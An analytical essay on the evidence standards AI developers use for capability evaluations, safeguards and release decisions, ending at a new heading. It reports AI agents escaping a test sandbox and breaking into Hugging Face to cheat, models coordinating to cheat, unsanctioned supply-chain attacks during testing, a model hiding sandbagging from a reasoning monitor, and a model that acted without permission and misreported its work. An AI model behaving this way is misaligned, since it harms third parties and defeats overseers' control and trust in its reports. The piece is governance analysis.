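In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security research, to selected customers of a more permissive tier called Daybreak Red. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*, the model helped OpenAI's researchers develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. The figures come from OpenAI, and outsiders have verified little of this so far. If they are even roughly right, one dishonest customer could do a lot of damage. Suppose that in the invented example, the one attacker in the restricted programme does ten times as much harm as each of the ten on the public service. The two forms of release are then equally dangerous, so the evaluation for the restricted one needs to be just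 as accurate.

Another objection is that a developer that misses a capability may also skip the stronger security the capability would have called for, making theft of the weights more likely. If this raises the chance of theft by one percentage point, and a theft is as harmful as publishing the weights, the expected harm from theft adds about 10 to the restricted ratio of 9, and the required sensitivity rises from 60% to 81%. A thief may keep the weights private, which would reduce the harm, but a one-point rise is not an extreme assumption for a model that states would like to have.

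Both objections are reasons to raise the standard for restricted access, by an amount that depends on the security and vetting. A third objection is that a model can do harm before anyone outside the developer has access to it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a dangerous-capability evaluation in which a model receives a known software flaw and has to turn it into a working attack. According to CSIS, which draws on OpenAI's preliminary account, the models escaped their isolated test environment and reached the internet. They exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, gained higher privileges, moved from system to system and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*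 reports that more than 1,000 agents were involved.

CSIS also describes earlier warnings. Weeks before the attack, models in training were accidentally given impossible tasks and used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits and cheat. OpenAI noticed when this caused an outage, patched the immediate flaws and resumed training. Within days the agents had rebuilt their communication channel, which they later used in the attack.

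Under the decision rule, the cost ratio for internal testing is not necessarily close to zero, even though the model has no outside users. This attack needed no malicious user and no release, and it came from the kind of test that is supposed to reveal the danger. Good elicitation gives a model tools and time and keeps refusals to a minimum, so thoroughly evaluating a capable model is itself risky. Testers need some idea of what the model can do before they know how strongly to contain the test. A quick screen in a sealed environment could give them that, with a fuller evaluation to follow once the containment is adequate.

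Outside evaluators face the same problem. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that models took 19 unsanctioned actions while AISI was testing their cyber abilities. Among other things, they tried to slip harmful code into open-source software and to set up false personas online. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was behind most of the 19, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was behind two.

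The attack also raises the question of whether OpenAI's earlier evaluations missed something. The Vanguard USA, citing the trade publication CyberScoop, attributes the summer's break-ins to OpenAI's 5.6 models. OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol at the High level of cyber capability, one step below Critical. A model is Critical if, for instance, it can plan and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish when given only a high-level goal. The attack on Hugging Face somewhat resembles this, but whether it meets the threshold depends on whether the company's systems counted as hardened and on how far a swarm of agents' actions are evidence of one model's capability. The High rating may have been correct, in which case the model was unsafe to test even though it was below the highest threshold.

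OpenAI concluded from later tests that the safeguards it was using for the public at the time would have prevented the incident. OpenAI was judging its own product, but its conclusion implies that the public version had protections that the internal test lacked. OpenAI has since required stronger containment, and the updated ExploitGym keeps the test environment offline throughout. Containment can still fail, and stopping a run takes time. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes an incident on 20 September in which an agent in training got round a network restriction and contacted a public chatbot. A monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic also told Axios that keeping a model internal does not automatically make it safe.

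### GPT-6 Astra and its three groups of users

OpenAI's decisions about Astra show that the evidence required depends on who uses a model. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level, based on a few days of internal evaluations and some expert assessments. This was weak evidence that Astra had the capability, but OpenAI considered it enough to restrict its own staff. It introduced isolated test environments, encrypted the model's weights and began monitoring every task in which Astra acted as an agent, including during training.

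By 1 September OpenAI had better evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of them in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws.

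The strongest evidence came from a few long trials that experts supervised without giving Astra any ideas. In one, Astra took 29 hours to break out of a widely used browser. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official version, and it did so in another 12 hours. In another, Astra started from an ordinary user account on a hardened operating system and gained full control within 12 hours.

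Two successes are enough to show that the ability exists, but they may not meet the definition, which refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems". Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, saw it solve 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target. A strict reader might have asked for more targets before accepting the Critical label, but OpenAI took the cautious course and accepted it.

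Once OpenAI had conceded that the model had the capability, another capability test could hardly have changed its decision. The company had to ask what would stop each group of users, or the model itself, from doing harm.

| Who uses Astra | What they get | Evidence the decision rests on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own staff and systems | The model with tools, under monitoring | A test of the model's behaviour that it must pass first, a trial period with restricted use, and alerts to people who can stop a task |
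| The public | A model that refuses advanced cyber work, with filters and monitors | Tests of the refusals and filters, and attempts by insiders and outsiders to get round them |
| Vetted defenders with Daybreak Blue | The model with far fewer refusals on security work | Checks on identity and account security, and tests of which tasks the extra access opens up |

The capability question remained open in biology, where OpenAI treats Astra as High but not Critical. The result depended on how testers counted refusals. On 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, well below the experts' 80%. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score was 90%. Leaving out the refused questions, as the nonprofit SecureBio does in its own tests, would give about 86%. A developer that cleared the model on the raw score would have been relying on refusals, which a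 vetted biologist with special access might not encounter and a person with the weights could remove. For the Critical level, OpenAI also tested a version without refusals. Astra fell short of OpenAI's provisional thresholds on all four current tests.

### How accurate are tests of safeguards?

If a model is certain to have a dangerous capability, the decision rule must replace the probability of danger with the chance that a determined attacker gets past the safeguards. Suppose 100 attackers will try, and the developer will accept one expected success. The safeguards may then fail against no more than 1% of attackers. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would need about 300 independent attempts by realistic attackers, all unsuccessful.

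Developers usually report something easier to measure, such as the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses. On a fixed set of adversarial cyber prompts, Astra refused 91.5% without its filters (95% confidence interval 88.4% to 94.4%), and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The comparison somewhat favors Astra, because other models wrote these prompts to defeat earlier versions of GPT. But half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so the result doesn't only reflect attacks Astra was trained on.

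A refusal rate of 91.5% would be poor protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 59% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and filters and account bans should stop many of them. OpenAI's more demanding test comes much closer to measuring what an official needs to know. It lets attackers adapt to Astra's answers, and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt within a given budget.

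Human attackers have also tested the whole set of safeguards. Four private organisations looked for jailbreaks (ways to get a model to give help it should refuse) and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. If each organisation counts as one attacker, no successes in four leaves an upper limit of about 53% on the chance of success. That limit is too high for ordinary criminals, who are less skilled than these testers and, unlike them, are not told which layer blocked them. However, OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, which it then tried to fix. Attackers also share their methods, so a jailbreak that works on many requests could help all 100 attackers at once. The average number of successes therefore understates the risk of a very bad outcome.

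Safeguards also have false positives, and stricter safeguards usually have more. SecureBio found that Astra's biological safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests they should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but allowed only 95.3% of harmless ones, down from 99%. If ten in every 10,000 requests were harmful, Astra would refuse about eight of them and about 470 harmless ones. Everyday questions are probably easier to recognise as harmless than SecureBio's, so the real number of harmless requests refused may be much lower. OpenAI still warned users that its checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

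OpenAI's misuse filter has two stages. A fast classifier decides whether a conversation concerns biology or cybersecurity, and if it does, a slower model decides whether to block the answer. The useful figure is therefore the combined accuracy of both stages, which OpenAI reports.

#### Two tests that disagree

Tests of whether Astra itself would break rules are harder to interpret. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and placed a tempting target in the surrounding test system. GPT-5.6 Sol went after the target in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Eastern Eye reports that in simulations AISI ran before the release, Astra carried out an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (an attack through software the target relies on) in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra sometimes went ahead after reasoning that the action was out of bounds.

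Both results could be correct, because the tests gave the model different reasons to misbehave. The simulations ran without OpenAI's standard safeguards, so they do not show how often the public version would attack anyone. Awareness of being tested could also have distorted either result. Transformer raises the possibility that Astra behaves well in order to pass, and *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critique of the company's evidence, argues that a model that fakes good behaviour could pass many of these tests. In a simulation, awareness might have the opposite effect, since a model that knows the targets are not real may see no harm in attacking them. On 9 September, OpenAI added a caution to its system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Because the results disagree, any single score for behaviour deserves little weight,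 even a perfect one.

Monitors are meant to catch what such tests miss, but they also have limits. The monitor that watches Astra's reasoning and actions runs alongside the model, so it may intervene only after the harm has occurred. In an experiment, OpenAI told Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of cases, compared with nearly all for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI told Astra only that its reasoning was monitored, the model did not hide anything. The experiment therefore measures Astra's ability to hide deliberate underperformance, not its tendency to do so, but it implies that a high detection rate for one model may not carry over to the next.

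#### Testing the vetting

Vetting is the part with the least public evidence. OpenAI verifies the identity of individuals, lets organisations apply for their teams, restricts access in high-risk jurisdictions and requires stronger account security from Daybreak Blue users. Its threat model includes stolen trusted accounts and use outside the approved purpose. Its description of the scheme gives no error rate, but a developer could measure one by hiring a team to apply under false identities. If the developer rejected 300 of these applications and accepted none, that would suggest that fewer than 1% of such applicants get in. The developer would need a separate exercise to measure how quickly it notices a stolen account.

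With GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI added some protection against both problems. By default, API requests must come from approved networks, and the company checks whether the model's behaviour matches what the user is authorised to do. IBTimes Australia reports that, without deployment safety instructions, the model exceeded its bounds in 0.07% of graded runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor. At the new rate, 100,000 runs would still produce about 70 violations. Whether that is tolerable depends on what a typical violation involves, which cannot be determined from the rate alone.

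### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic also tried to offer related models to the public and to a smaller group. It presented Fable 5 as a safer version of Mythos 5, its strongest model for cybersecurity. In June 2026 both went offline after the US government barred foreign nationals from using them. Two weeks later the government allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, but Fable 5 remained unavailable.

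Bringing back the more dangerous model first makes sense if officials trusted the evidence about the users more than the evidence about Fable's safeguards. A short list of infrastructure companies is fairly easy to check, but four red teams cannot complete the testing needed to show that a model will resist every attacker on a public service.

Critics thought the government's decision was a damaging false positive. Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) quotes Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, who said that hardly anyone in the industry saw a factual basis for the action. He had reviewed Amazon's analysis of research on Fable and found no risks beyond those of other publicly available models, including Chinese ones. His argument concerns the relative harm of false positives and false negatives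 more than accuracy, because blocking Fable prevents little harm if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. The argument needs evidence that the other models are as capable as Fable. Amazon's analysis was also not entirely disinterested, because Amazon supplies much of Anthropic's computing.

The same month, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers, although it said the model did not cross the company's own risk threshold. It acknowledged that the model could pose unforeseen risks, especially in combination with other tools, and gave this uncertainty as a reason for a phased release. In terms of the decision rule, OpenAI was confident enough in its negative result to release the model to a small group, but not yet to everyone. It also opposed making government approval of customers permanent. The model was involved in unsanctioned actions during testing in the following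 summer months, which suggests that the caution was reasonable, though limiting customers does not prevent harm that starts inside a test.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September because of its behaviour in tests. The model sometimes continued a task without asking for permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and failed to report accurately what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company sets a particularly high bar when it releases a model to users.

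The model was less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, which was an improvement. But persistence can also lead a model to go beyond what its user has allowed, so OpenAI had to weigh the improvement against that risk. A false alarm would do fairly little harm, because customers already had GPT-6 Astra and would miss only what its successor added. A developer in that position can reasonably reject a model on modest evidence of bad behaviour.

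The decision did not make the model safe for OpenAI's own use. Staff who train or test it still face the risks that led to the attack on Hugging Face. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* emphasised sandboxed environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal deployment, and protection against misuse and misalignment at scale once outsiders have access. The evidence for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra from the public is therefore of little use in judging whether its sandbox is strong enough. The sandbox has to be tested separately, preferably before the model enters it.

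### Evidence for publishing weights

A decision to release open weights cannot rely on safeguards or vetting, so it again depends on capability, meaning what a skilled person could get from the model after changing it. A test of Astra's default version would have shown a 2.4% success rate at writing exploits, while the same underlying model reached 92% with most of its refusals lifted. Retraining can also add abilities. CSIS describes a study in which researchers used fine-tuned genomic models to design thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. The work required experts and a laboratory, which limits who could repeat it, but testers who only asked a general model questions would have learned little about what such a team can do.

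OpenAI applied this reasoning when it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It used its own training methods to fine-tune the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, for biological and cyber tasks, as an attacker might, and concluded that even this version did not reach the High level in either field. On most of the biological tests, open-weight models that were already available came close to the modified model, so publication would add little to what attackers already had.

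The exercise is better evidence than a test of the ordinary version, because few attackers could match OpenAI's methods and computing power at the time. But attackers have since had more than a year to find better methods, and OpenAI cannot withdraw the model if they succeed. The comparison with existing models has the same weakness as the EU's rule for similarly safe models, because small increases can add up from one release to the next. A fixed reference would help here too, as would a wider safety margin than the developer would leave for a service it can switch off.

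## Standards that developers set for themselves

When OpenAI concluded that its modified gpt-oss-120b fell short of the High level, it applied a definition it had written, used tests it had chosen and left the decision to its own managers. Other leading developers work in much the same way. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, reports that 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. Some laws now require such frameworks, but developers still write them.

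### What counts as proof

Anthropic asks developers for a "strong argument". For example, if a model could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, its developer should argue that the model will not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether they use the product or steal the weights. Anthropic does not specify what level of confidence counts as "strong". It explains that it cannot yet say in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, and it concedes that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment.

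The argument for a model's safety must be stronger when the danger is greater, but this standard is stated only in words. An argument that a model will not sabotage its developer's work "may initially be relatively simple" while the risk is only plausible. Once models can automate AI research, Anthropic wants "very high evidentiary standards", because by then the models may be producing much of the evidence about their own safety and could manipulate it.

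In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI comes closer to a statistical standard, because it wants evaluations with "high precision and high recall". Recall is another word for sensitivity, and precision is the share of flagged models that are dangerous. OpenAI gives no figure for either. A figure for precision would be hard to interpret, because precision depends on the prior. The hypothetical evaluation with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a precision of 69% if one model in five is dangerous, but only 32% if one in 20 is.

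OpenAI runs automated tests on every model that falls under its framework and sets "indicative thresholds" for the scores in advance. An internal group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results. If the scores stay below the thresholds, the group may conclude that the model is neither High nor Critical and stop there. Otherwise it can conclude that the model has reached one of those levels or ask for a more expensive "deep dive", such as testing by human experts or a laboratory study. Its verdict also reflects "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. Setting the thresholds in advance makes a bad result harder to explain away, but a bad result doesn't oblige the group to find that the model is dangerous. Because a good result can end the inquiry, the automated tests need high sensitivity, as any screening test does.

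The capability thresholds are vague too. OpenAI's High level in biology requires that a model give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools available in 2021. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that this could mean enabling 0.01% of novices to make a weapon or enabling all novices to do so. A larger version of the laboratory trial with novices could estimate the share, but OpenAI would still have to decide what share is meaningful. The trial also gave its control group the internet of 2025, so it measured a different gain from the one in OpenAI's definition.

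The table compares the two frameworks.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer should show | A "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely | For a High or Critical model, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Confidence required | No number | No number |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy | Company leadership, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group |
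| Who can object | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, staff, and outside reviewers in some cases | A board committee that oversees decisions, staff, and outside experts if the advisory group consults them |
| Internal use | Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model adds significantly to certain risks | Critical models need safeguards during development, and High models mainly before deployment |

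Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trust and the board normally learn of a decision only after the executives have made it, but they must approve it when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that competitors' models pose anyway. Anthropic must arrange an outside review if the trust requests one, or if a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public report omits information that readers would need to judge the risk. Reviewers can criticise Anthropic publicly unless the trust's review is private, but they cannot stop a release. A separate outside audit, roughly once a year, checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

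The 30-day rule means that staff may use a more dangerous model for weeks before anyone outside sees an analysis of it, which is a real gap after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI has since made its own arrangements stricter. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework. In November OpenAI described a system in which a model must pass one safety review before internal use and another before release. It has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, so its involvement does not appear to be automatic.

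OpenAI also tries harder to bring out a model's abilities when users will have more access to the model. It fine-tunes a model before testing if it plans to publish the weights, as it did with gpt-oss. This is a sensible way to decide how thorough a test should be, but it doesn't specify how sure anyone must be of the result.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework follows a similar pattern. The company sets early-warning scores below its capability thresholds. When a model reaches a threshold, staff write a safety case, and an internal governance body must find it adequate before release. The same applies before large-scale internal use if the threshold concerns AI research abilities. xAI did publish a number in its August 2025 risk management framework, which accepts a model for deployment if it answers fewer than one in 20 restricted requests. But that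 figure limits how often safeguards fail on a chosen set of requests, not the chance of misjudging what the model can do. As with Astra's refusals, an attacker who keeps trying may still get an answer.

### Safeguards without a finding

When test results are inconclusive, developers can use precautionary classification, which means treating a model as having reached a capability threshold because they cannot rule the capability out. OpenAI did this in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. The company had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it classified the system as High in biology and chemistry and switched on the matching safeguards. In February 2026 it did the same for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, which was its first launch at the High level in cybersecurity.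 When OpenAI announced in August that Astra might be Critical, it cited its earlier preparations in biology as a precedent.

This makes sense under the decision rule. The developer is choosing whether to release the model with or without safeguards, and safeguards that annoy some users do much less harm than keeping a harmless model off the market. Suppose that leaving the safeguards off a dangerous model is 999 times as bad as putting them on a harmless one. To justify leaving them off, the evaluation would have to be as accurate as the one for open weights in the earlier example. No developer can demonstrate that accuracy, so it should apply the safeguards and focus on testing whether they work.

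That testing needs its own standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that for safeguards against misuse it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". In the framework, OpenAI lists claims a developer might make, for instance that malicious users cannot get round the model's refusals. It also promises a measure of effectiveness and a pass mark for each safeguard, but the framework doesn't give the pass marks.

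OpenAI requires stronger evidence for removing safeguards than for adding them. If a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but only if it can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the competitor. The stricter standard for removal is reasonable because mistakenly adding safeguards usually does less harm than mistakenly removing them.

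Precaution is harder when the prescribed response is expensive. OpenAI's 2025 framework required it to "halt further development" of Critical models until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level, but it announced the rewrite after it had preliminary evidence that Astra might already be Critical. It confirmed the classification in September and set out the model's safeguards in the same announcement. The halt therefore lasts only until OpenAI itself decides which safeguards are adequate, so a false alarm may cost the company much less than the word "halt" suggests.

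Anthropic took a related approach to AI research capability, which it had long tried to rule out in its models. On 10 February 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but wrote that ruling this out confidently was getting harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Because of this difficulty, it had already promised a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold, so the analysis no longer depended on that determination.

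### Mythos 5 and novel weapons

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. It also reported that the model had not crossed CB-2, the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which seems to conflict with the first finding.

Both can be true because CB-2 requires more than significant help. Under Anthropic's definition, the model must "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. Anthropic describes the case in some detail:

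- The attackers might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities.
- With the model, they could do everything from designing the agent to spreading it.
- Without it, and with nothing better than the AI models of 2023, they would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.
- The weapon could cause a catastrophe comparable to Covid-19 or worse.

A model that halved a specialist's working time would significantly help such a team, but the team would still need the specialist. Mythos 5 could therefore have done well on many biology tests without meeting the definition.

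The definition leaves Anthropic a lot of room for judgement. Nobody can run the whole test, since that would mean developing the weapon. Evaluators can compare a model with specialists on separate tasks, such as designing a molecule or correcting a failed experiment, but someone then has to decide whether the combined results meet the definition. Suppose a model matches the specialists in design and testing but not in working out how to spread the agent. It falls short if the team must be able to complete the whole project, but qualifies if replacing the specialist who was hardest to find is enough. The definition also gives no success rate. Specialists often fail too, so it is unclear whether a model that succeeds half as often as they do is a substitute.

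Anthropic had also revised the threshold's wording on 26 May, two weeks before it published the verdict. A version from March 2025 covered models that could "substantially uplift" the weapons development of moderately resourced state programmes. If Mythos 5's help extends to such programmes, a negative verdict would have been much harder to defend under that wording. Anthropic says the May revision better tracks the threat it is concerned about, and its *Risk Report* (2026) from August has a section on the change.

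There is a good argument for the new wording. Any powerful research tool helps a well-funded laboratory, so a threshold based on help alone might flag models that do not remove the main obstacle. But Anthropic was presumably already testing Mythos 5 when it changed the definition, and outsiders cannot tell whether early results influenced the change. The company could remove much of this doubt by publishing its verdict under both wordings, as METR published results for GPT-5.6 Sol under each of the three scoring methods.

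If a model crosses CB-2, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections, or stronger ones, to more kinds of biological and chemical work, and to advise policymakers on the most worrying threats. Its recommendation for the industry as a whole is much more demanding. Developers should be able to argue that even well-funded attackers could not reliably get round the safeguards or cause a catastrophe with stolen weights, which would probably require security strong enough to resist most operations by leading state hackers. A wrong verdict on whether a model crosses CB-2 would matter far more if Anthropic had bound itself to this recommendation. A mistake could also affect more than one model, because Anthropic cleared Opus 5 partly on the grounds that Mythos 5 was stronger in biology and chemistry. If it was wrong about Mythos 5, the case for both would be weaker.

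### A threshold with a number in it

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research contains numbers, but people with access to the same evidence still disagree about whether the company has met it.

It is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation dramatically accelerates AI progress. For the second, Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubling of the rate of progress, compared with both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. It must also be "plausible" that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem "likely" if the trend continues. The factor of two is precise, but "expect", "plausible" and "likely" are different standards of proof, and Anthropic attaches no probability to any of them.

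The August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR reviewed the report with access to an unredacted version. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) says METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's own figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. But Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying in November that, from her reading of METR's later findings and Anthropic's policy, it looks as if the threshold has been crossed.

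That later assessment estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with an interval from roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The threshold is in the middle of that interval. A more precise definition of the threshold would not help officials agree on this result if some presumed danger until Anthropic ruled out the acceleration and others presumed safety until someone demonstrated it.

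On 10 November, Anthropic made its own determination that it had met the threshold, in a filing for its planned stock market listing. Zinner quotes the company as basing this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, Anthropic had said in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The statements are compatible because the system card is about a single model, while the filing is about where the company's research is heading. Acting on an expectation is sensible here because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it has taken place. Anthropic admitted in an earlier filing that it had previously noticed such an acceleration only afterwards.

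A finding based on a forecast is also harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. The consequences of the finding are unclear. An outside review is compulsory only if the trust requests one or a model crosses the threshold, and Anthropic says its newest released model has not crossed it. The company told investors it was still evaluating the implications.

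Anthropic had also revised this threshold twice during the year. In April it clarified that the doubling applies to AI progress, not researchers' productivity. In July it decided that the threshold would not be met if overall progress stayed constant or slowed, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. It reasoned that such a trend might continue without accelerating. The July revision took effect a week before METR judged Anthropic's models. Progress was speeding up at the time, so the change may not have affected the verdict.

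### Anthropic's commitment to pause

A developer can also change what it commits to do in response to a finding. In the version of its policy that took effect in May 2025, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of causing a catastrophe unless it had put measures in place to keep the risks below acceptable levels. In February 2026 it replaced this commitment with two lists. One contains measures the company plans to take whatever its competitors do. The other contains more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, about which Anthropic writes, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

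Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on the combined actions of all developers. If a careful company stopped development while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast AI advances, and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic says this situation has not arisen yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

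Anthropic kept a narrower commitment to delay. If the company has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon match it, Anthropic will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. This commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Under a second commitment, if there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as strong as theirs.

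These conditions shift the burden of proof. The old policy required Anthropic to have adequate safeguards before it could continue. The new one requires a delay only if there is good evidence about other companies' unreleased models or safety measures, and Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions hold. Even a perfect evaluation of its own model would not be enough to require a pause. Anthropic may still pause voluntarily and says it would strongly consider doing so in other cases.

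In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a two-part commentary, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on, and that this will make it harder for laboratories and governments to trust one another. He also thanks the company for announcing the change before it had to act on the old promise. In the second part, he writes that because Anthropic can rewrite the policy at any time, "the central principle is trust". GovAI is more favourable, and considers honesty about constraints better than commitments that a company would not keep. However, it thinks the overall effect depends on how Anthropic carries out the policy and how its competitors respond.

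Anthropic can change its policy through a light procedure. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so it need not give advance notice. It issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some revisions tightened the rules. In April, for example, the trust gained the power to demand an outside review and to approve the reviewers.

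The policy rewrite may even have made Anthropic more honest in its findings. When a positive finding can stop a company's work, everyone involved has a strong reason to want a negative one. In February, Anthropic said it could barely rule out the threshold for AI research. In November, under a policy that attached a lighter burden to the finding, it announced that it had met a revised version of that threshold. One case proves little, and the evidence had also become stronger in the meantime. But it suggests a trade-off in any framework that a developer applies to itself, because the more a finding burdens the developer, the less outsiders can rely on the developer to make it.

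### The conflict of interest

Even an honest developer may set too lax a standard, because it loses the revenue when it wrongly restricts a model, while most of the harm from a model it wrongly clears falls on other people. In the invented example, the developer should clear a model only if the probability of danger is below 1%. If it bears the whole loss from a wrongful restriction but only a tenth of the harm from a wrongful clearance, the cut-off that best serves its own interest is about 9%. The required sensitivity then falls from 96.4% to about 64%. Customers also bear some of the loss from restrictions, which narrows the gap between the two cut-offs, and lawsuits or a damaged reputation could narrow it further. When a framework requires only a "strong argument" or "holistic judgment", outsiders can't tell which cut-off the developer is using.

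Developers reply that they know most about their models. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, points out that most research happens inside the leading companies, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how fast AI is progressing (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Developers can also test a model while it is still in training and act on the result the same day. If an outside body took months to assess a model, the developer would often have replaced it before the assessment was finished.

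Developers also publish much of their reasoning, sometimes to their own disadvantage. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, and that the tests in one field had not been designed to establish the sixfold safety margin it had promised. Outsiders could hardly have found these faults from the scores alone. OpenAI has also made decisions to its own disadvantage. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September and acknowledged that this had hurt it competitively.

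Published reasoning is useful only if readers can check it, and on AI research they largely cannot. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but says that the details are commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to speed up. Both reasons may be genuine, and the second supports keeping the details from the public, but it does not explain why the developer should decide which details are too dangerous to share.

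The companies don't claim that their own standards are sufficient. Anthropic writes in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which safety arguments are adequate and for countries to harmonise their standards of evidence. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes OpenAI's call for international standards with "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". Without waiting for a regulator, each company could publish the highest probability of missing a capability that it is willing to accept for each form of release, so that others can compare the figures.

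## What the law lets regulators set

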